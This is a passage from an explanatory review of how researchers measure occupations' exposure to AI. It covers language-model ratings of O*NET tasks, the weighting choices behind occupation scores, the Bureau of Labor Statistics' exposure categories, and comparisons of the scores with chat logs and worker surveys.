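To show that this is feasible, they rated all 18,796 tasks in a 2026 release of O\*NET. They collected about 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026 and 19,000 academic abstracts. For each task, search software selected up to six relevant passages. An AI model received these passages and O\*NET's survey data on the occupation, such as how often workers meet face to face and how exact they have to be. It then split the task into parts, rated each part, and gave an overall label with its reasons and sources. They used three models with public weights so that other people can run them.

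They kept the four classes but updated them for AI agents, which can plan several steps and use a browser.

- E1 now means that an agent with ordinary browser and office access can halve the time.
- E2 applies when the agent would need deeper access to a company's own systems, long-running monitoring, or software that meets strict compliance rules.
- E3 applies only if understanding images or video is the main obstacle.
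- E0 includes tasks that are more than half physical and those that need a regulated sign-off in person.

Under these definitions, an adjusting entry could be E1 if the books are in a spreadsheet and E2 if they are in a closed accounting system. The O\*NET statement doesn't specify where the books are kept.

With the added evidence, changing the temperature altered fewer than 1.6 percent of labels. The evidence also changed the labels themselves, with many more tasks rated as having no exposure (E0) and fewer as depending on added software (E2 and E3) than in GPT-4's 2023 labels. The researchers attribute the drop in E2 and E3 to agents that can now do some of this work directly, and the rise in E0 to more cautious rating.

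They then checked 200 tasks on which a model gave different labels with and without the evidence. Five people chose between the two labels without seeing the reasons for them. A majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1 percent of cases and the other label in 24.3 percent, though the paper's abstract puts the first figure above 72 percent. All five were authors or members of the research group, and they often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The evidence-based scores also tracked records of actual AI use somewhat more closely than the scores given without evidence.

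These results suggest that a model rates tasks differently, and probably better, when it has more information. They are weaker evidence that the news articles made the difference. Only about 60 percent of occupations had even one task with a relevant passage, and coverage was poorest in physical work such as construction. For tasks without a passage, the model had to rely on O\*NET's descriptions and its own judgement. The prompt added the passages and the O\*NET data together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

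The choice of model still mattered. With the same evidence and rubric, customer service representatives scored 50 percent with one model, 54 percent with another and 88 percent with the third. The models agreed much more closely on data entry keyers, which scored 39 to 52 percent, far below the 89 percent in the 2023 data. Market research analysts scored 75 to 84 percent, up from 53 percent. Some of these changes from 2023 come from a different way of weighting tasks within each occupation, so they don't measure the effect of the new labels alone.

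Mouchel and colleagues also consider the objection that researchers should use the strongest commercial model, since rating AI's abilities requires knowing a lot about AI. They answer that outsiders can't audit such a model or see its training data. That is a good reason to publish ratings from open models, but it doesn't show that those ratings are more accurate. As the researchers say, nobody has a set of correct ratings to compare them with.

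### How far the measures agree

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues converted several exposure measures to the same list of occupations and compared each one with wages. One measure came from a 2017 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who had experts label some occupations as automatable or not and trained a classifier to label the rest.

| Basis of the measure | Correlation with wages | Two of its five most exposed occupations |
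|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels for whole occupations (Frey and Osborne) | −0.56 | Telemarketers, tax preparers |
| Suitability for machine learning | −0.07 | Concierges, mechanical drafters |
| Word pairs in patents (Webb) | 0.27 | Astronomers, marine engineers |
| Abilities linked to AI progress (Felten and co-authors) | 0.54 | Genetic counsellors, actuaries |
| E0 to E3 classes, 2023 | 0.42 | Survey researchers, interpreters |
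| Patents matched by meaning | 0.18 | Air traffic controllers, nuclear medicine technologists |
| Model ratings by the International Labour Organization | 0.28 | Data entry keyers, billing clerks |

The older measures tend to find low-paid work more exposed, and the newer ones find the opposite. Much of the difference probably reflects changes in technology. Frey and Osborne treated creative and social skills as obstacles to automation, which made sense before machines could write fluently.

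The measures mostly disagree about which individual occupations are most exposed. In the seven lists of the five most exposed occupations, only data entry keyers appear twice. This is a strict test of agreement, because small differences can push an occupation out of the top five, but newspapers tend to quote these lists more than other parts of the studies.

The measures agree better on broad groups. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues averaged them, the most exposed groups were business and finance, computing and mathematics, sales, and office support. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) also built its own measure. CEA's *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports conclusions similar to those of earlier studies, including Frey and Osborne's and the 2023 GPT-4 study. The similarity can only be loose, since those two studies found opposite relationships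 between exposure and wages.

Eloundou and colleagues tested their scores against earlier measures more formally. Together with wages, the earlier measures explained 60 to 72 percent of the variation in the new scores. The measures of routine manual work and exposure to robots had clear negative links with the new scores, so part of this agreement may come from the divide between physical and desk work. The abilities-based score added almost nothing once the others were included, even though it also ranks office and professional work highly.

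Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that accountants are more exposed to language models than stonemasons are, but whether accountants are more exposed than actuaries depends on which measure they choose.

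## From task ratings to occupation scores

In public debate about AI and jobs, people usually quote a score for an occupation, or the number of workers in occupations whose scores pass some threshold, rather than the rating of a single task. To calculate occupation scores from task ratings, researchers have to decide how much each task counts and how much credit to give for AI tools that nobody has built yet.

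### The formula and a worked example

The first step turns exposure classes into numbers. A task with no exposure (E0) scores 0, and a task that a model alone can speed up (E1) scores 1. Tasks that need added software (E2) or image tools (E3) score δ, the integration weight, which is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. The score for occupation k is then

ε(k) = Σ_i π(k, i) · β(k, i)

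Here β(k, i) is the score of task i, and π(k, i) is its task share, the estimated fraction of the occupation's working time spent on it. The shares add up to 1, so the result also lies between 0 and 1.

The shares and classes below are invented for illustration and use the five accounting tasks from O\*NET.

| Task | Task share | Class | Contribution at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise audits and decide their scope | 0.35 | E0 | 0 |
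| Prepare adjusting journal entries | 0.25 | E1 | 0.25 |
| Establish tables of accounts and assign entries | 0.20 | E2 | 0.10 |
| Examine inventory to verify entries | 0.15 | E2 | 0.075 |
| Prepare reports on audit findings | 0.05 | E1 | 0.05 |

The accountant's exposure is 0.475. It falls to 0.30 if only direct exposure counts (δ = 0) and rises to 0.65 if tasks that need added software count in full (δ = 1). The score is 0.30 + 0.35δ, so it exceeds 0.50 when δ is above about 0.57.

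A score of 0.475 doesn't mean that AI could do 47.5 percent of the job. The two E1 tasks take up 30 percent of this accountant's week, so a model that at least halves the time for both would save 15 percent of the week or more.

Very different jobs can also get the same score. At δ = 0.5, an occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks scores 0.5, and so does one that is half E1 and half E0. Workers in the second job could use a chatbot for half their tasks today, while those in the first would have to wait for software.

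### How much each task counts

O\*NET doesn't record hours, so researchers have to get task shares some other way. The simplest is to count every task equally. Eloundou and colleagues did this in some of their estimates and gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones in others. The choice of weights matters for the invented accountant. The middle row assumes that the audit report is the only supplemental task.

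| Weighting | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented time shares | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.65 |
| Core tasks count double | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| All tasks count equally | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

At δ = 0.5, weighting tasks equally instead of by time share raises the accountant's score from below 50 percent to well above it, with the same ratings. The score rises because equal weighting reduces the share of the audit work, which takes the most time and has no exposure. In an occupation whose longest task was rated E1, equal weighting would lower the score.

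Another option is to have a language model estimate the fraction of time workers spend on each task, as economists at Anthropic did with the company's model Claude. They used those fractions to average task scores into occupation scores. This can account for a rare task that takes days, but O\*NET doesn't record hours, so it can't be used to check the estimates. They then averaged occupations into broad groups, weighted by number of workers. By this method, language models could in theory help with 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90 percent in office and administrative ones.

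That last step can also change a result. Suppose a group has one occupation with 90,000 workers and a score of 0.8, and another with 10,000 workers and a score of 0.2. The group's score is 0.74 with employment weights and 0.50 with equal weights.

In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) estimated task shares from O\*NET's surveys of workers. They converted the seven frequency answers into times per year.

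| Survey answer | Assumed times per year |
|---|---|
| Yearly or less | 1 |
| More than yearly | 4 |
| More than monthly | 24 |
| More than weekly | 104 |
| Daily | 260 |
| Several times daily | 780 |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 |

For each task, they multiplied each of these numbers by the share of workers who gave that answer and added the results, counting workers who never do the task as zero. Suppose 80 percent of workers do a task, half of them daily and half more than weekly. The average is 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 104), or about 146 times a year. Dividing this average by the sum of the averages for all of the occupation's tasks gives the task share.

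This works as a measure of time only if all tasks take equally long to do once. Suppose an accountant spends 15 minutes a day on journal entries and writes four 20-hour audit reports a year. The entries take 65 hours a year and the reports take 80, yet the method gives the entries 65 times the weight of the reports. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that the method may give too little weight to rare, lengthy work. Whether this overstates or understates AI exposure depends on whether the lengthy work is exposed.

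The method does use real differences that equal weighting ignores. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so equal weights would give any three of them about 16 percent of the total. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that the three largest tasks account for about 31 percent on average. Occupations concentrated on fewer tasks also tend to pay more, about 6 percent for each standard deviation of concentration, a pattern the usual alternative weights don't show. This suggests the shares contain information about jobs, although a link with wages can't confirm that they measure hours. The estimates cover 12,495 tasks, about two thirds of the O\*NET list.

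Bouquet and Sheffi used these shares to estimate how much American labour falls into each exposure class. Tasks directly exposed to a chatbot took up about 15 percent, tasks that need added software about 40 percent, and tasks with no exposure about 45 percent. When they measured labour by its cost instead, the tasks needing software rose to 51 percent and the unexposed ones fell to 34 percent, because people who do unexposed work earn less. "Half of work is exposed" and "two thirds of pay goes to exposed work" could therefore both describe the same ratings.

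### How many workers count as exposed

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) tested how much such choices change the number of workers classed as exposed. They had seven models with public weights rate the 18,796 tasks from their earlier study, again under rules updated for AI agents. They then used Bouquet and Sheffi's task shares to turn the ratings into occupation scores, and counted the workers in occupations scoring above 0.5.

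The experiment had a two-by-two design. Seven models rated every task once with added context and once without it. The context resembled that of the earlier study and included news and research passages, O\*NET survey data, and instructions to rate each task by the part that takes the most time. The researchers then combined the models' scores either as a simple average or with weights calibrated to records of people's use of Claude.

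| US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 | Simple average | Calibrated to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Without added context | 69.0 million (53%) | 49.9 million (38%) |
| With added context | 39.0 million (30%) | 30.1 million (23%) |

GPT-4's 2023 labels, combined with the same δ of 0.5, give 36.2 million exposed workers, or 28 percent. Depending on the version, the 2026 index gives either far more exposed workers than that or somewhat fewer. The four versions differ only in context and calibration, so comparing them isolates the effect of each. Differences from the 2023 figure are harder to interpret because the models, the rubric and the instructions all changed.

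Adding context to the calibrated version moved 136 occupations, with 19.8 million workers, below the 0.5 line and none above it. The context may have corrected models that were too optimistic, or the instruction to focus on the longest part of a task may have made them too strict. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the models received all the context together, as in the earlier study.

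The choice of δ had an even larger effect. The next table shows the number of workers above 0.5, in millions, for the two versions with added context.

| δ | GPT-4 labels from 2023 | 2026 index, simple average | 2026 index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Between δ = 0 and δ = 1, the count of exposed workers rises more than thirteenfold with the 2023 labels and three-and-a-half-fold with the 2026 simple average. The newer index depends less on δ because it has fewer tasks in the classes that δ affects. GPT-4 put 41 percent of tasks in E2 or E3, while the 2026 models put between 12 and 24 percent there. Six of the seven 2026 models also rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did. As a result, the calibrated index gives a higher count of exposed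 workers than the 2023 labels when δ is 0.25 or less, and a lower count when δ is 0.5 or more.

Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no evidence can determine the right δ, because choosing it means deciding how much unrealized potential should count today. This is partly true. An official deciding who needs retraining this year has reason to use a low value, while someone planning a ten-year training programme has reason to use a high one. But evidence can show whether the missing software has since appeared and whether it halves the time. Researchers could check a sample of the tasks that GPT-4 rated E2 in 2023 to see how many now have working tools, which would help anyone who uses δ as a forecast.

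The ranking of occupations also depends on δ. When δ is 0.5, the calibrated index and the 2023 labels rank occupations in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order. When δ is 0, the correlation is only 0.54.

Even at δ = 0.5, the scores of individual occupations changed a lot. Between the 2023 labels and the calibrated index, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. The falls were mostly in physical work or work that depends on live interaction, and the rises were mostly in work with analysis and documents.

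These revisions changed which income groups appear exposed. The table shows average scores for the lowest-paid and highest-paid fifths of workers.

| Version, at δ = 0.5 | Lowest-paid fifth | Highest-paid fifth | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels from 2023 | 0.177 | 0.498 | 2.8 |
| 2026 index with context, simple average | 0.127 | 0.493 | 3.9 |
| 2026 index with context, calibrated | 0.086 | 0.418 | 4.9 |

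The shift towards higher wages is mainly proportional. Scores fall for both groups, so the absolute gap between them stays between 0.32 and 0.37, but the scores of low-paid workers fall by a much larger fraction. The shift is clearer in the share of workers whose occupations score above 0.5. Under the 2023 labels, this share was 4.7 percent for the lowest-paid fifth and 34.2 percent for the highest-paid fifth. In the calibrated index, the shares are 0.5 and 38.4 percent. A retraining programme that applied this threshold to the calibrated index would reach almost no low-paid workers.

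Calibration accounts for more of the proportional shift than context does, and it may introduce a bias. Claude's users mostly do knowledge work, so calibration favours models that give low ratings to other kinds of work, whether or not AI could help there. Mouchel and colleagues therefore recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do. But that version may also understate exposure in low-paid jobs, because the news and research passages cover offices much better than physical workplaces. The raters were also fairly small models assessing what larger ones can do, which may have made their ratings conservative, and no outside group of people checked the labels.

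### Scoring occupations or scoring workers

All these calculations give everyone in an occupation the same score. Economists argued over that practice before language models became popular. In the 2013 working-paper version of their study, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, which they defined as a probability above 70 percent. They rated whole occupations, so every worker in a high-risk occupation counted towards the 47 percent.

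Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn disputed Frey and Osborne's estimates in a 2016 study for the OECD. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but in an OECD survey of adults, only 24 percent of these clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Arntz and her co-authors used the survey to estimate how the risk varied with the tasks workers reported, then predicted each worker's risk. Keeping the 70 percent threshold, they put about 9 percent of US jobs at high risk.

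Arntz and her co-authors started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so the two studies didn't disagree much about what machines could do. Their results differed largely because they used different units of analysis. If an occupation has a risk of 75 percent and every worker is assigned that figure, all of them are at high risk, but if individual risks range from 40 to 90 percent, only some are. Variation can also move workers in lower-risk occupations into the high-risk group. But many of Frey and Osborne's occupations had probabilities close to 0 or 1, so allowing for differences between workers moved many more people out of that group than into it.

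The 9 percent figure may be too low. Surveys don't capture everything that matters about a job, so predictions for individual workers tend to cluster nearer the middle than the true values do, and fewer of them exceed a high cut-off such as 70 percent. The studies are good evidence that counts of jobs at risk depend on whether researchers score occupations or workers, but neither figure is a reliable forecast.

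Both estimates also predate tools such as ChatGPT. According to slides from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Frey and Osborne rated many writing, programming and customer service jobs as relatively safe. In a 2025 study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, these occupations were among the most exposed.

Most recent exposure indices again score whole occupations, because O\*NET describes occupations. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) revives the objection that this hides differences between workers. It combines a language model's task ratings with British surveys in which workers say how important each task is to their own job. Two accountants can then have different scores if one mostly keeps books and the other mostly meets clients. This method has a weighting problem too, because a task's importance isn't the same as the time spent on it, but it uses each worker's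 own answers instead of an average for the occupation.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the government's employment projections, used other researchers' exposure scores for several years before it published its own. Slides it presented at the National Academies show that it used scores from Felten, Raj and Seamans, and later from Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations its analysts should study. On August 27, 2026, it published its own ratings, which classify occupations' AI exposure as low, moderate, high or very high.

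The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) draws on five outside sources rather than the bureau's own task ratings. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that three of these sources estimate theoretical exposure from AI's abilities, while the other two use records of how people use Claude and Copilot.

One source was Eloundou and colleagues' study, which has six scores for each occupation. Three are based on human ratings and three on GPT-4's, with δ set to 0, 0.5 and 1 for each. The bureau converted each score into a percentile rank, the percentage of occupations that score lower, and took the median of the six ranks. For example, a hypothetical occupation with ranks of 48, 64, 70, 76, 85 and 91 would have a median of 73.

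Taking the median avoids choosing one δ or one set of raters, but in effect it treats all three values of δ as equally reasonable. An occupation with many E2 tasks will tend to rank low when δ is 0 and high when δ is 1, and the median doesn't show this difference. The scores at δ = 0 are more useful to someone who cares only about today's chatbots.

Ranks also make it easier to compare sources that use different units, but they discard the level of exposure. If AI improved equally at every occupation's tasks, the ranks would stay the same. The categories therefore can't show how many Americans have highly exposed jobs, or whether that number is growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) presents the categories as a way to compare occupations with one another.

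The top category has 206 occupations, including web developers, customer service representatives and personal financial advisors. Firefighters, dental hygienists and housekeeping cleaners are in the lowest. The lower end is probably more reliable. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a comparison of seven exposure measures by the Budget Lab at Yale, which found close agreement that plumbers had minimal exposure and more disagreement about the most exposed jobs. Most of the bureau's sources are about language models, so even a reliable "low" rating applies to software and doesn't cover robots.

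The bureau warns that its categories are not forecasts of job losses, wages or the use of AI, and that they don't distinguish tools that help workers from tools that replace them. It also notes that the underlying measures generally treat tasks as independent. Its own job projections differ widely within the top category. From 2025 to 2035, it expects customer service representative jobs to fall by 5 percent, or 141,800, and web developer jobs to grow by nearly 4 percent.

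## Checking exposure scores against records of AI use

Exposure ratings are predictions, and by 2025 enough people were using AI at work for researchers to compare the predictions with what workers did. AI companies have logs of conversations with their chatbots, and economists have surveys of workers. Neither source records use as O\*NET tasks, so researchers have to convert the data, and their methods affect how well the ratings seem to predict use.

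### How companies match chats to tasks

If someone asks a chatbot why two columns of a ledger don't match, a researcher has to decide which of nearly 19,000 O\*NET tasks the request belongs to, if any, usually without knowing the person's job. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all used language models to make this decision.

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) matched a million conversations from free and Pro accounts to O\*NET task statements. They arranged the statements in a tree, from broad kinds of work down to single tasks, and had the company's model Claude follow one branch at each level until it reached a statement. To protect privacy, they counted AI as used for a task only if the task had at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. About 36 percent of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their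 tasks, and only 4 percent in at least three quarters.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) matched 200,000 US conversations with the Copilot chatbot from 2024 to O\*NET's 332 intermediate activities. The researchers chose this level because a programming question from a data scientist can look just like one from a web developer. For each conversation, they recorded the user's goal and the AI's action separately. If someone wants help printing a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to train others to use it. In 40 percent of conversations, the goals and actions had no activity in common.

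They then gave each occupation k a score:

a(k) = Σ_j w(k, j) · [f(j) ≥ 0.0005] · c(j) · s(j)

Here w(k, j) is the weight of activity j in the occupation, and f(j) is the activity's share of all chats. The bracket equals 1 if that share is at least 0.05 percent and 0 otherwise. c(j) is the share of the activity's chats in which Copilot completed the user's task, and s(j) is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. They calculated the score once for goals and once for actions, then averaged the two. They chose the 0.05 percent threshold because it left the fewest occupations with none or all of their work covered. The threshold strongly affects how much work appears to be covered, so they recommend using the scores only to compare occupations.

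The three companies also define a chat differently. The OpenAI details below come from Bick and colleagues, who compared the three datasets.

| Company | What counts as one chat | What the chat is matched to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A whole conversation | One O\*NET task |
| Microsoft | A whole conversation | Every intermediate activity that fits |
| OpenAI | One message from a user, read with the ten messages before it | One intermediate activity |

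An accountant who revises a report over twenty messages counts once in Anthropic's data and twenty times in OpenAI's. The matched occupation may also differ from the user's own. Handa and colleagues point out that some questions about nutrition come from dietitians and others from people planning their own meals.

Even a perfect match between exposure scores and chat records wouldn't show what share of the workers who do a task use AI for it. The number of chats about a task also depends on how many people do the task and how many chats each use takes. Suppose 30 percent of workers do one task and 10 percent of them use AI for it, while 3 percent do another and 60 percent of them use AI for it. If each use takes one chat, the first task has more chats (3 per 100 workers against 1.8), although its adoption rate is a sixth as high.

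### Anthropic's penetration measure

Anthropic's economists later turned the company's logs into a score for each task, which they call penetration. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined work-related use of Claude in August and November 2025 with the 2023 exposure ratings. The formula, as Mouchel and colleagues write it out, is

penetration(i) = [use(i) ≥ 100] · [β(i) ≥ 0.5] · α(i)

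Each bracket again equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first sets a minimum of 100 work-related records of the task, or about 0.0025 percent of Claude's traffic. The second requires a 2023 score of at least 0.5, which means that GPT-4 had rated the task E1, E2 or E3. The last term, α(i), gives more weight to use that automates the task:

α(i) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (chats(i) · auto(i) + API(i)) / (chats(i) + API(i))

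chats(i) is the number of work chats, and auto(i) is the share of those chats in which the user hands over the task and has little further involvement. API(i) is the number of requests from software that calls Claude directly, all of which count as automated. A task that people only ever do together with Claude gets a weight of 0.5, and a fully automated one gets 1.

Suppose "Prepare adjusting journal entries" had 300 work chats, 40 percent of them automated, and 100 software requests. The fraction is (120 + 100) / 400 = 0.55, so the penetration is 0.775. The penetration would be 0 if the task had only 99 records in total. It would also be 0, with any number of records, if GPT-4 had rated the task E0 in 2023.

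Above the minimum, extra use doesn't raise the score, so penetration shows that people use Claude for a task but not how many workers do. Massenkoff and McCrory averaged the task scores into occupation scores, weighting each task by the estimated time workers spend on it. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers scored 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers were in occupations that scored zero, such as cooks and bartenders.

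Computer and mathematical occupations as a group scored 33 percent, compared with a theoretical 94 percent under the 2023 ratings. Part of this gap comes from the weighting, which counts between half and all of the time spent on each task that meets both conditions. These tasks therefore take up between 33 and 66 percent of the group's working time.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the minimum of 100 records and the half weight are judgement calls. Occupations stayed in almost the same order under the many alternatives they tried, but different choices could still change the percentages.

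### How the filter favours the 2023 ratings

Massenkoff and McCrory count the use of a task only if its 2023 score is at least 0.5. This suits their question of how far people have automated the tasks that language models could speed up, but it makes penetration a poor test of the ratings. Use of a task that GPT-4 rated E0 is never counted, so penetration can't show that the rating was wrong.

Mouchel and colleagues compared the ratings with penetration for the 16,956 tasks they matched, of which only 1,288, or 7.6 percent, had positive penetration. On a held-out set of 3,391 tasks, they measured how often a task with positive penetration had a higher rating than a task without it, counting ties as half. The 2023 ratings scored 76.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

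Much of that success was automatic. In the held-out set, 1,528 tasks had 2023 scores below 0.5, so they counted as unused by definition and always ranked below the used ones. They made up almost half of the 3,134 unused tasks. Among the 1,863 tasks that could have counted as used, the 2023 ratings got only 54.3 percent. The newer ratings that Mouchel and colleagues made with seven open models got 64 to 67 percent on the same tasks. Part of that lead came from a finer scale with fewer ties, but the newer ratings still got 60 to 64 percent when rounded to the old three values.

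Massenkoff and McCrory also report how Claude use was distributed across the 2023 classes without the filter. The table shows this alongside the share of tasks in each class.

| 2023 class | Share of O\*NET tasks | Share of Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| E1, direct exposure | 13.5% | 68% |
| E2 and E3, exposure through software or images | 41.4% | 29% |
| E0, no exposure | 45.1% | 3% |

On average, an E1 task had about five times as much use as a typical task, and an E0 task about a fifteenth as much. These averages are much better evidence for the ratings than the penetration scores are. Both this finding and the near-chance result could hold if a few very popular tasks, such as programming, account for most of the volume. GPT-4 rated those correctly in 2023, but its choice between E1 and the other exposed classes does little to predict which of the remaining tasks people use Claude for.

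Use of AI for an E0 task doesn't prove the rating wrong. A task counts as exposed only if AI can halve the time it takes, and a nurse may use AI to word a form when most of the task is physical. Mouchel and colleagues' own uncalibrated index scored 159 of the 1,288 tasks with recorded AI use as unexposed, and they found that most such tasks involved some drafting or paperwork.

Microsoft's scores don't use the 2023 ratings, so comparing the two isn't circular in the same way. They correlate at 0.73 across occupations and 0.91 across broad occupational groups. But language models also rated whether Copilot had completed each task and how much of the activity it could handle, so Microsoft's scores are partly another model's rating of what AI can do.

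### Asking workers directly

A survey can ask people what their job is, which is the main thing researchers have to guess from chat logs. Bick and colleagues added questions about generative AI to a national online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, with about 5,000 respondents in each round. They weighted the answers to match government labour statistics. The results combine four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026.

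Respondents typed in their job title, and the researchers matched it to an occupation. Each worker then saw the ten detailed work activities with the highest importance ratings for that occupation. Workers marked the ones they performed, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. The adoption rate for an activity is the number of people who use AI for it divided by the number who do it. Bick and colleagues call activities "tasks".

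By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Reading documents to gather technical information had the highest adoption rate, at 61 percent. No respondent used AI for driving vehicles to work sites or collecting specimens from patients. The ranking of activities by adoption stayed fairly stable between survey rounds, which suggests that the answers weren't mostly noise. The survey misses work outside the top ten activities and AI that workers don't notice, such as automatic writing suggestions, so the researchers treat their overall figures as a lower bound.

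They then calculated how much of the difference in adoption each exposure measure explains.

| Exposure measure | Across occupations | Across activities |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability for machine learning (2018) | 0.6% | not tested |
| 2023 ratings, direct exposure only (δ = 0) | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Word pairs in patents (Webb) | 22.8% | not tested |
| 2023 ratings, δ = 0.5 | 40.2% | 33.8% |
| 2023 ratings, δ = 1 | 49.6% | 43.9% |
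| Abilities linked to AI progress (Felten and co-authors) | 52.9% | not tested |

Bick and colleagues report that exposure scores explain 5 to 53 percent of the variation in AI use across occupations and 7 to 44 percent across activities. The 5 percent figure leaves out the 2018 measure, which explains almost none of the variation.

The table also gives some evidence about δ, the weight given to tasks that need added software. The 2023 ratings predict adoption best when those tasks count in full, and very poorly when they don't count at all. By 2025 workers probably had much of the software that GPT-4 had been told to imagine. This supports using a high δ to predict where people now use AI, though it doesn't settle how many workers to call exposed.

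Exposure scores predict much less about individuals. A worker's occupation explains about 18 percent of the variation in whether that person uses AI at work, and an exposure score for the occupation explains 8 or 9 percent. Which activity a worker is doing explains 11 percent of the variation in whether they use AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises this to 44 percent, because some people use AI for much of what they do and others for almost nothing.

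The largest errors follow a pattern. The table compares actual adoption with what the 2023 ratings would predict, at δ = 1.

| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% |
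| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Clerical workers use AI much less than predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that they may have weaker technology skills, less reason to experiment, or rules against entering confidential data. Workers who use AI more than predicted tend to have more freedom in how they do their jobs. The figure for construction equipment operators may be imprecise, because the researchers included any occupation with at least 20 respondents. With a sample of 20, a rate of 61 percent has a margin of error of about 21 points either way.

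Data entry keyers and customer service representatives are also among the three occupations with Anthropic's highest penetration scores, which seems to contradict the survey. Both results can be right, because a survey of workers' own use of AI misses automation that bypasses them, the kind that matters most for employment. Massenkoff and McCrory find that customer service tasks increasingly appear in requests from software, and a company can run such software without any of its representatives using a chatbot.

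### Why chats pile up in a few activities

Bick and colleagues also compared their survey with the three companies' data by calculating, for each source, the share of AI use in each of O\*NET's 332 intermediate activities. The ordinary correlation below is based on the sizes of the shares, and the rank correlation only on their order.

| Sources compared | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
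| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 |

All the ordinary correlations are below 0.4, but the rank correlations are clearly higher, so the sources agree moderately on which activities people use AI for more and poorly on how much more. A few very large shares cause most of the disagreement. The top ten activities account for 46 to 61 percent of use in the companies' data and 22 percent in the survey. In each comparison between a company and the survey, a single activity accounts for at least half of the total squared difference.

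These activities have very general names. The most common in OpenAI's data, "Edit written materials or documents", accounts for 15.1 percent of chats, but the occupations for which O\*NET lists it employ only 2.4 percent of workers. The most common activity in Anthropic's data is designing computer systems or applications, and in Microsoft's it is gathering information from physical or electronic sources.

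Far more than 2.4 percent of workers edit text, but O\*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task. If an accountant pastes in a draft and asks for clearer sentences, the O\*NET task is "Prepare detailed reports on audit findings". A lawyer who does the same is drafting a legal document, and a scientist is writing up research. The classifier has only the text of the chat, so it tends to label all three as editing. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help with data. O\*NET would count this as researching a topic in the professor's field, but a classifier may assign it to a data analysis activity that O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

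The error grows when researchers trace tasks back to occupations, because editing by accountants then counts as AI use by occupations that list editing. Bick and colleagues therefore think occupation scores based on chats, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are likely to be inaccurate. Microsoft's method credits every occupation that lists the matched activity, but accountants still get no credit for editing if O\*NET doesn't list it for them.

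The survey has limitations too. Respondents could choose only from their own occupation's ten activities, so an accountant who mostly uses AI for editing had to report it under some larger task or not at all. The survey also counts people, while logs count chats, and a few heavy users can produce a large share of the chats. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring different things. Bick and colleagues suggest that researchers with chat logs should sort them by basic activities such as writing, where the evidence is stronger, rather than by O\*NET's detailed tasks. Writing is the most common use of AI in both their earlier survey rounds and OpenAI's data.

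### Low use and low capability

People may not use AI for a task that it could do well. In 2023, "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" was rated E1, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no use of Claude for it. They still think the rating is right, since legal limits or the need for a person to check the result could explain the lack of use. People may also use AI on other platforms. Mouchel and colleagues note that legal professionals often rely on specialized services, which don't appear in Claude's logs.

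Bick and colleagues express this as a simple rule. Worker i uses AI for task t if

g(t) > μ(t) + ξ(i) + ε(i, t)

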